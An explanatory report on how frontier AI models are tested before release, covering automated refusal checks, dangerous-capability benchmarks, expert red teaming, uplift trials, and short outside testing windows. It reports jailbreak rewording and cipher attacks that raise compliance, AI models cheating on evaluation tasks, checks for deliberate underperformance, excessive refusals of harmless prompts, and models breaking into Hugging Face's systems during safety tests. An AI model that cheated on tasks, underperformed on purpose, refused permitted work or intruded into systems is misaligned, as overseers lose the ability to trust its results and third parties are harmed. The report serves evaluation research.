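# Why evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities take longer and cost more than automated safety checks

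## What separates a dangerous-capability evaluation from an automated safety check?

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a developer releases one, its staff and often outside testers run a long series of tests on it. Some are automated safety checks, in which software sends prompts to the model and other software grades the replies, usually on whether the model refuses harmful requests. Others are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what the model could do, or help a person do, to cause severe harm if it did not refuse. Developers are concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own, for instance by copying themselves to other machines.

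Capability evaluations can be automated or involve people, though they have a reputation for being slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, contrasts automated evaluations, which run fairly quickly, with expert red teaming and human uplift studies, which need skilled people and take longer.

### A refusal check, step by step

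A refusal check consists of a set of prompts, the model's replies, a grading model and a score. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics such as fraud, harassment and self-harm. A script sends each request to the model under test and stores the reply. The grading model, also a language model, then receives both and returns a 1 if the reply contains substantial content that helps with the request, or a 0 if it does not. The score is the share of 1s. Of the 56 models tested, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 helped with fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o with 30%, and eight models, including Mistral's, with more than half.

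Developers run similar checks on their own products. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company's report on the model's tests.

Such a check costs little to run. It might use 5,000 prompts of 100 tokens each and get replies of 500 tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For each reply, the grading model might need 300 tokens of instructions and write a verdict of 50 tokens. In this example, both models cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

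| Step | Tokens per prompt | Tokens for 5,000 prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prompt | 100 | 0.5 million input | $2 |
| Model writes its reply | 500 | 2.5 million output | $50 |
| Grader reads instructions, prompt and reply | 900 | 4.5 million input | $18 |
| Grader writes its verdict | 50 | 0.25 million output | $5 |
| Total | | | $75 |

All the token counts and prices in this estimate are ordinary assumptions. *RAS* (2026), a recent study of refusal, caps replies at 512 tokens, and *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) limits its graders to a short structured verdict. Reply length affects the total most. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens per prompt, as one that reasons at length might, the total would be about $615. Xie and colleagues report that using GPT-4o to grade the replies to their 440 requests once cost $3 and took 20 minutes. At that rate, grading 5,000 replies would cost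 about $34, compared with $23 in the table. A small model they trained for grading did the same work in about ten seconds on a single graphics processor.

The sum leaves out the labour of building the check. Six members of the SORRY-Bench team labelled 7,040 replies by hand so that they could train graders and compare them with human judgement. Every later run reuses that work. The small grader they then used agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A search for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety study of African languages, human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a grading model's labels.

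Cheap automated grading also makes very large audits possible, and one suggests that a model's refusal rate alone is a poor measure of its safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 7.1 million replies from 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and used two other models to grade them. How often a model refused harmless prompts was unrelated to how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones (the correlation was −0.03). Airavata-7B, for example, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one set but still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. The two graders agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about harmful compliance, the measure a safety team would most want to be reliable.

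### The question behind a capability evaluation

A refusal score measures how a model responds to specific requests with specific wording. That is far from enough to assess severe harms, because refusals can fail. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), thieves may steal a model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away. Rewording alone can also get past refusals. GPT-4o's compliance rose from 30% to 95% when Xie and colleagues rephrased their requests with a persuasion technique they label misrepresentation.

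Evaluators therefore try to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version of the model for this, with its refusals removed or reduced. The Frontier Model Forum says this is good practice because ordinary safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic further training.

Grading also differs. A refusal grader has to recognise that a reply offers real help, but the procedure doesn't test whether a recipe in that reply would work. A capability evaluation has to establish whether it would, so someone must either know the right answer or test the recipe. For weapons, few people know the answer, and legal and safety constraints rule out most testing.

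Evaluators need a threat model before they write any test questions. This is an explicit account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and what now stops them. Developers vary in how carefully they write these down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. The policy of Magic, an AI company, describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer-science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies give only a label such as "terrorists" or "low-skilled actor", and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker for CBRN or cyber misuse. The omission affects the tests, because a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. In one of Zhang's examples, whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred depends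 on how much time and money the attacker has.

The policies then set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Unlike a small change in a refusal score, a result near a threshold can lead the developer to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

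To judge whether a model's help is meaningful, evaluators need a baseline that measures how well people perform without the model. They must decide how skilled the participants should be, how much time they get, what they earn for success, and whether they may search the web. These choices affect the result.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources open to them. Evaluators can express it as a difference or as a ratio between two groups. If 5% of the control group complete a task and 20% of the group with the model do, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 4. If the rates are 50% and 65%, the difference is again 15 points but the ratio is only 1.3. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, which they write as

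U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it,

because it has no unit and so allows comparison between tasks that use different scores. When nobody in the control group succeeds, U becomes infinite, and they treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

The flag needs care in small trials. With 20 people in the control group and a true success rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds, which makes the ratio U infinite by luck. U also has a ceiling when the measure is a success rate. If half the control group succeeds, U cannot exceed 2, however good the model is. A trial report should include both numbers and the group sizes.

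Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look weak.

### Benchmarks, expert red teaming and human uplift trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on the practical side of biology research, such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about laboratory scenarios that call for practical know-how. Software can run and score benchmarks like these, and another team can repeat the run. Even so, evaluation practices differ between laboratories, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes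 consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

A low benchmark score is often more useful than a high one. The Frontier Model Forum regards it as evidence of acceptable risk if a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to guide an untrained person through it. Benchmarks also reach saturation, when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

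In expert red teaming, specialists act as adversaries, probing a model by hand and judging its responses. They can follow up a suspicious answer, change tactics and notice dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but their findings are harder to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues note that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can all alter the outcome, and that a team which finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-team exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely compare the results with what the same person could have found by web search. Experts can show that a model gives dangerous help, but they rely largely on their own judgement to decide how much it adds to what an attacker already has.

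In a human uplift trial, experimenters randomly give some participants access to a model and compare their results with those of a control group. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, the model working alone, to show whether the participants contribute anything or only pass on its output.

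Trials measure uplift more directly than the other methods, but they use safe substitutes for the real task. They can overstate uplift, because the experimenters supply a goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find, or understate it, because a small trial may miss an effect that a larger one would detect. A large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse.

Developers usually start with the cheap tests. In the Frontier Model Forum's sequence, a developer first compares a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks. If the results are inconclusive, the developer tests for "bottleneck" abilities, the skills whose absence now stops most would-be attackers. The last step is to simulate a large part of the attack, with or without human participants, and developers never reach it with many models.

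### Refusal against capability, automated against human-run

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates a test's method from its objective. A benchmark, for example, can serve several objectives. The Forum's account of biological evaluations lists knowledge questions, practical tasks and tests of safeguards as benchmarks. According to the taxonomy, tests of safeguards are more likely to be automated than tests of maximum capability, which is probably why people confuse method with objective. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of test.

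| | Mostly automated | Run by people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | SORRY-Bench; developers' checks on single harmful requests | Specialists who try to jailbreak the finished product |
| What could the model do, or help a person do? | LAB-Bench and other question sets | Expert red teaming of a helpful-only model; human uplift trials |

Capability tests take longer and cost more than automated safety checks mainly when people run them, or when they are automated but last many hours or need a secured environment, such as attacks on a simulated network. This is not true of multiple-choice tests. At the prices and lengths assumed above, 2,400 questions would cost about $25, a third of the bill for the refusal check, because an answer key replaces the grading model. The Forum estimates that developers can finish an assessment built mostly on automated benchmarks within days. Refusal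 tests are also not always cheap. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) names refusal testing as a part of red teaming that software can do, and implies that other parts still need people.

A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Anthropic ran cyber evaluations on Claude Opus 4.8 with and without its safeguards. The model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of the tasks when the safeguards were off, but about level with it when they were on. A team that tested only the safeguarded version would have missed the gain. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, by contrast, complied with 67% of the SORRY-Bench requests, which is a poor refusal score but not evidence that the model could give competent help with a pathogen.

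Automated safety checks sometimes count a lack of ability as caution. Xie and colleagues put their requests into simple ciphers, which most of the models could not follow. The check counted the resulting nonsense as refusal, so the same Mistral model's compliance fell from 67% to zero. GPT-4o handled one of the ciphers better, and its compliance rose from 30% to 46%, so the more capable model was rated less safe. The reverse error occurs in capability tests. A model that declines to discuss virology will score low on a virology benchmark whatever it knows. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as good practice to confirm whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

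## How long do the evaluations take, and how long do testers get?

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in April 2025, gives the AI industry's own account of how long dangerous-capability evaluations take. The Forum describes three types of assessment: relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. Each combines several evaluations with an analysis that uses their results to judge risk. The Forum estimates how long the first two types take, but for the third it only warns about the cost.

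### The Forum's three types of assessment

A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark results with those of earlier models. The benchmarks can include biology question sets and SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The developer can stop there if the new model is weaker than one already judged safe, or if it is about as capable as an earlier model and will use the same safeguards. According to the Forum, the assessment takes days and is often enough for models behind the frontier and for small improvements. The method is less reliable near a capability threshold, where a small rise in a benchmark score could correspond to real progress towards a dangerous ability.

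If attackers lack laboratory technique, a bottleneck assessment might test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. Developers may compare the novice's performance with that of PhD-level experts. If the novice still falls well short with the model's help, they take that as evidence that the obstacle remains. The work can include further automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes another round of elicitation. For a model near a threshold, the Forum estimates that all this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results call for deeper investigation.

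That estimate counts from when the team receives the model, so it excludes the time spent building a threat model, writing questions with specialists and measuring how well experts answer them. A developer can reuse much of that work until newer models saturate the test, so the first evaluation in a domain should take longer than later ones.

In a threat simulation of a biological attack, novices might attempt a series of laboratory steps that stand in for making a weapon. In a cyber simulation, the model might have to find unknown weaknesses in test software and build a complete attack without human guidance. The Forum doesn't say how long these simulations take, but it calls them "extremely resource intensive" and says running them for every model may be neither feasible nor informative. One laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks.

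The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the risk from AI systems in general, then applying the results to representative models. That would save money, but the results would often come from models older than the one awaiting release.

Two weeks is long compared with a refusal check that finishes in under an hour, but it is not long for a decision about weapons. The Forum gives no cases, staff hours or budgets to support its estimates. They cover only testing by the developers' own teams, because the Forum left outside testing for a later publication.

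A slow assessment does not always delay a launch. Some developers add safeguards as a precaution and finish the detailed assessment during a limited release. Others run benchmarks throughout training to learn early which models need closer study. Some are also trying to evaluate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and then use automated measures to confirm that later changes were small. The Forum does not yet consider those techniques reliable.

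### The Forum's members and their interests

The Forum's members are companies whose models need testing. In June 2025 they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. The board listed in its *Annual Report* (2025) has one person from each of the six. On its page *Our mission*, the Forum describes itself as a non-profit that is funded by members' fees, is overseen by a board of their representatives and does not lobby. But it does advise governments. Its *Publications* page lists comments to US agencies on evaluation standards and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

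The Forum's members have reasons to stress how slow and expensive the work is. Each extra week of testing can delay a product and keeps specialists from other work, so members have an incentive to test only a few models thoroughly. High costs are also an argument against laws that require testing, and if such laws pass, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. But the members also run many of these evaluations and know what they involve. Outside testers, who would gain from longer testing periods, agree that the work needs time, which makes the basic claim more credible.

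People agree less about who should decide how much time testers get. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum acknowledges that evaluations designed and led by outsiders often need "substantial time and resources", especially when they involve new methods, and that manual attempts to defeat a model's safeguards often do too. Even repeating a developer's full set of tests is expensive, so outside assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. But the Forum sets no minimum period for this work. Its members choose when to bring in outside testers and how deeply those testers may look.

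### How much time outside testers have had

Developers do not always disclose how long outside testers had access to a model. The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the periods that developers and testers have made public. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and advises readers to consult the originals. The entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agrees with METR's own report, and the entry for GPT-5.5 agrees with that of SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. The other periods in the table below are less certain because they rely on miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR reports.

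Two of the testers are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The last row is for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) described the kinds of access it had to that model, but not how long the access lasted.

| Model and date | Tester | Time reported | Weekdays, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
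| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
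| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – | METR |

Most of these testing windows lasted about a week. UK AISI had the shortest, with three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, decided not to assess that model formally. According to miclchen, Anthropic said the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was arranged at "fairly short notice".

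The testing periods in the table do not decline steadily. METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, since it includes only periods that somebody chose to disclose. The testers were also looking for different things.

Some earlier models had longer testing campaigns. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but did not say how long each expert had access. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o from March to June 2024, and the model came out in May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. That fits the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but METR's longer evaluation of GPT-5 came a few months later.

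Reported lengths can differ even for a single evaluation. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and their system card lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR reported three weeks.

### Why a day of access is not a day of testing

METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and published a dated log of that period. Much of the two weeks passed before METR could measure the final model.

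| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gains access to the checkpoint's visible reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and advises METR to repeat its tests |
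| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review |

METR collected all its published results for the final model after the warning on 12 November. About six days then remained, counting two weeks from the first access, and the preliminary report went out two days later. The earlier work was still useful. For instance, METR had read through an early checkpoint's failed attempts to learn which of METR's own tasks were faulty. But a tester with only the second checkpoint and a deadline of 12 November would have had nothing reliable to report.

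METR gave the model 170 tasks, most of them in software, and allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt. In the refusal check priced earlier, the model reads and writes about 600 tokens per prompt, so one attempt that reaches METR's limit uses as many tokens as roughly 53,000 of those prompts. METR found that the model gained little from tokens beyond the first 5 million, but METR had to allow more than that to find out.

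People then had to check the output. A monitoring program based on GPT-5 screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27, confirmed cheating in 14, and rescored the 14 as failures. They also identified seven broken or unclear tasks. Excluding these raised the model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, by about 28%. Staff scored two longer software projects by hand and reviewed a sample of the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future evaluations. It did not complete a fully like-for-like comparison with Codex, OpenAI's own software for running the model as an agent.

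METR also needed information that no test could provide. It asked OpenAI whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, and whether the company knew of techniques that would greatly improve the model's performance. METR based part of its conclusion on the answers, which it did not verify independently. The confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the report before publication.

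During SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, three specialists with doctorates spent only about 22 hours in total talking to two checkpoints, or a little over seven hours each. The team also ran its question sets at least ten times and gave the newer checkpoint computer-based design tasks in biology. SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the model's safeguards, and it remained uncertain whether a determined user could get round them. US CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, but according to miclchen, Anthropic's system card mentions only that the week included at least two or three days of red teaming.

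More time would not have solved all of SecureBio's problems. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content, but the model still refused most attempts at many of the protein-design tasks, which left too few results to interpret. Two of the three specialists had similar trouble when they asked about their own areas of virology. A helpful-only version of the model would have improved those tests more than another week with the same checkpoint.

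Even with better access, METR did not get a time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered robust. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

SecureBio's access ended two weeks before OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, so the release date alone does not explain why the window was short. A developer needs some of that time to study the findings and strengthen its safeguards, and the model may change again in the meantime. But the company largely decides how to divide the last few weeks between outside testers and its own staff.

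### What testers complained about in July 2026

In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also said they had to share one access point with other testers. The developer limits traffic through it, so they soon reached the cap and could not run large evaluations before the model came out. Bigger tests were also using more computing power and becoming too expensive to build.

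Axios doesn't give the number of testers or list the models, so we can't tell from the article how common the problem is. The complaint about having only days is consistent with most of the windows in the table above. Sharing an access point could matter just as much. Suppose the access point handles 2 million tokens a minute and four testers share it equally, so each can use 720 million tokens a day. An evaluation of 385 runs at 5 million tokens each needs 1.9 billion tokens, or 2.7 days of continuous use. At METR's limit of 32 million tokens per run, it needs 12.3 billion, or 17 days. If a bug forces the tester to start again, both figures double. On these assumptions, UK AISI's three working days would be just enough for one pass at the smaller size, with no time to read the results.

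Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the fact that companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly or insists on another week risks losing access to the next model. METR has also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion based on confidential information. METR understood that the company would check only for trade secrets, and reports that the review did not alter its findings.

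Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued against concentrating on the weeks before release, because a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of Hobbhahn's argument. It wrote in its 2025 report that misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, but that autonomous and deceptive abilities could be dangerous before any release.

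Earlier access would also leave testers with less to do in the final weeks. They could connect their software, find broken tasks and get answers from the developer while training continued. They would still have to repeat the important measurements on the finished model, because nobody can yet reliably predict its abilities from an earlier checkpoint.

### Rules on testing time

Two documents from 2025 give 20 business days as a minimum. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. The other, AEF-1, is a standard for third-party evaluations, and it describes at least 20 business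 days as "often necessary" when the system under test is substantially new.

Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, and none of the evaluations in the table lasted that long. METR came closest, spending three weeks on GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint four weeks before release, so its access may have met the standard even though its active work did not. Both texts allow for shorter periods. For example, a developer could argue that an update like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, is not substantially new. That argument is weaker when a model is close to a capability threshold, because even a small improvement might push the model over it.

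The European figure is also about twice the Forum's upper estimate for an ordinary bottleneck assessment. Some of the difference may come from who does the testing. A developer's own team can talk to the people who trained the model and already has its testing software connected to the model. METR, an outside tester, waited five days for OpenAI to answer its most important questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

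In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that this period comes before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so it may end well before the public release. The 30-day maximum contains about 21 weekdays, which is roughly the shortest period that the European code recommends.

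The order also provides for classified tests of cyber capabilities. National security agencies use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers are then asked to hand over those models. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation would have federally funded research centres do the assessment, and accepts that this would add time and cost.

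Reuters reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of the cyber tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. In September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not have to disclose how many of the 30 days the government had used.

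## What can question sets and expert red teams show about biological and chemical weapons?

SecureBio could run its biology question sets on GPT-5.5 within eight days because specialists had already written and checked the questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological evaluations and found that question sets like these were the most common kind. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

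### How specialists write a test about weapons

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants first wrote a threat model for each field, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about problems an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

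A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people that knowledge, so the team asked about information that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and the team took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls.

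The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which suggests the safer questions can reasonably stand in for the hazardous ones. But two models are a small sample, and both are weak by today's standards.

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 questions, so each cost about $48. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* packages the current version, which has 3,668 questions, so that anyone can install it and run it on a model.

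The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower and much harder. Its developers worked with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most of the 322 questions are about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong, and many include an image. The writers aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

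That looks like a poor result, but the scoring is strict. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training and testing of an open-weight model, sets out the rules for the version its developer used. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and no others. With seven statements there are 127 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds less than 1% of the time, against 25% on WMDP. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all seven right is then

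0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21,

which is close to the experts' average. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 52% judges about 91% of the statements correctly. It is still better than the expert, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

LAB-Bench tests whether a model would be a useful assistant for biology research in general. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that was deliberately added to a published laboratory protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, many of whose questions remind them of a science quiz.

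OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by rewriting 108 of its questions so that the model had to write a short answer instead of choosing one. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience then took the test. The median scientist scored 42%, while the experts' consensus scored 54%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The choice of baseline therefore matters, because a model that scored 48% would beat the median scientist but not the consensus.

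SecureBio also often gives experts only a subset of a test's questions. On its test of very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions.

### Why a finished test does not stay useful for long

Running a question set costs little. Reflection put the 107 text-only questions of the VCT to each model three times and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per reply. Even if every reply had reached that limit, each model would have written about 21 million tokens, which would cost about $420 at the $20 per million output tokens assumed earlier. Repeated runs are cheap enough that SecureBio maintains a public dashboard of its results, covering models from nine companies over more than three years.

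But these tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the highest achievable level. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that LAB-Bench and WMDP had largely reached saturation and that the VCT had not. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores for four models. Three scored between 83.2% and 86.4%, with margins of error of about two points, so the scores barely distinguish them. Future models are also unlikely to reach 100%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that scores on the WMDP biology questions levelled off well below that, which suggests that some answers in the key are wrong.

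Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why easy questions stop being useful. It places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. In its simplest form, the information a question gives about a test-taker's ability is

p(1 − p),

where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 95%. A benchmark on which models score 95% therefore needs about five times as many questions to measure them as precisely as one on which they score 50%. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, and that recent models had improved mainly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

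Harder questions take more work to write and grade. World-Class Biology, the SecureBio test of rare knowledge, has only 96 questions. Each comes with a reference explanation and an expert's list of what a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. Reflection used three language models as a jury to grade the answers, but experts had to write those lists first.

Small tests are also less precise. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of almost ten points. The five best models that Reflection tested were within one point of each other, so their order means very little.

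Web access creates further work. When OpenAI let its models browse during its biological tests, it blocked certain sites and used a classifier to flag runs that might involve cheating. Staff then read every flagged run.

### What it meant when models scored below the experts

A low score used to be reassuring. If a model can't solve laboratory problems as well as a specialist, it can't replace the specialist an attacker lacks, so its help is probably limited. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for WMDP, which tests knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for giving dangerous help.

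The argument had a weakness even when models were poor at biology. The attacker who most needs help is a novice, and a novice can learn from a source without expert-level knowledge. It is more relevant to compare a model with what the novice could find by searching the web. A model could score well below specialists and still be more useful than a search engine.

A low score can also reflect refusals. When SecureBio ran the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions. It also refused more than half of the questions in a separate molecular biology test, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Those questions may have been easier, so the higher score doesn't prove that Opus 4 knew more.

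In any case, the models now beat the experts on most of these tests.

| Test | Experts | Models | Source for model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, rewritten by OpenAI | Median 42%, consensus 54% | All below 42% in August 2025 | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mean 22.1% in their own fields | GPT-5.5: 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33% | 13 open-weight models: 43.2% to 59.3% | Reflection |
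| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Median below 31% | 13 open-weight models: 48.3% to 61% | Reflection |
| World-Class Biology | Mean below 14% | GPT-5.5: 53.2% | SecureBio |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model at first scored 43.8% on the VCT, about twice the virologists' average. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every virologist who took the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. The VCT can still show which of two models is better, since a score of 52% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But a developer can no longer use the test to argue that its model falls short of the experts.

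In August 2025, even OpenAI's best model scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, although all the models in that comparison had beaten the average human score on a separate set of virology questions. A developer that ran only one of the two tests could have concluded that the same model was better or worse than the human baseline, depending on the test.

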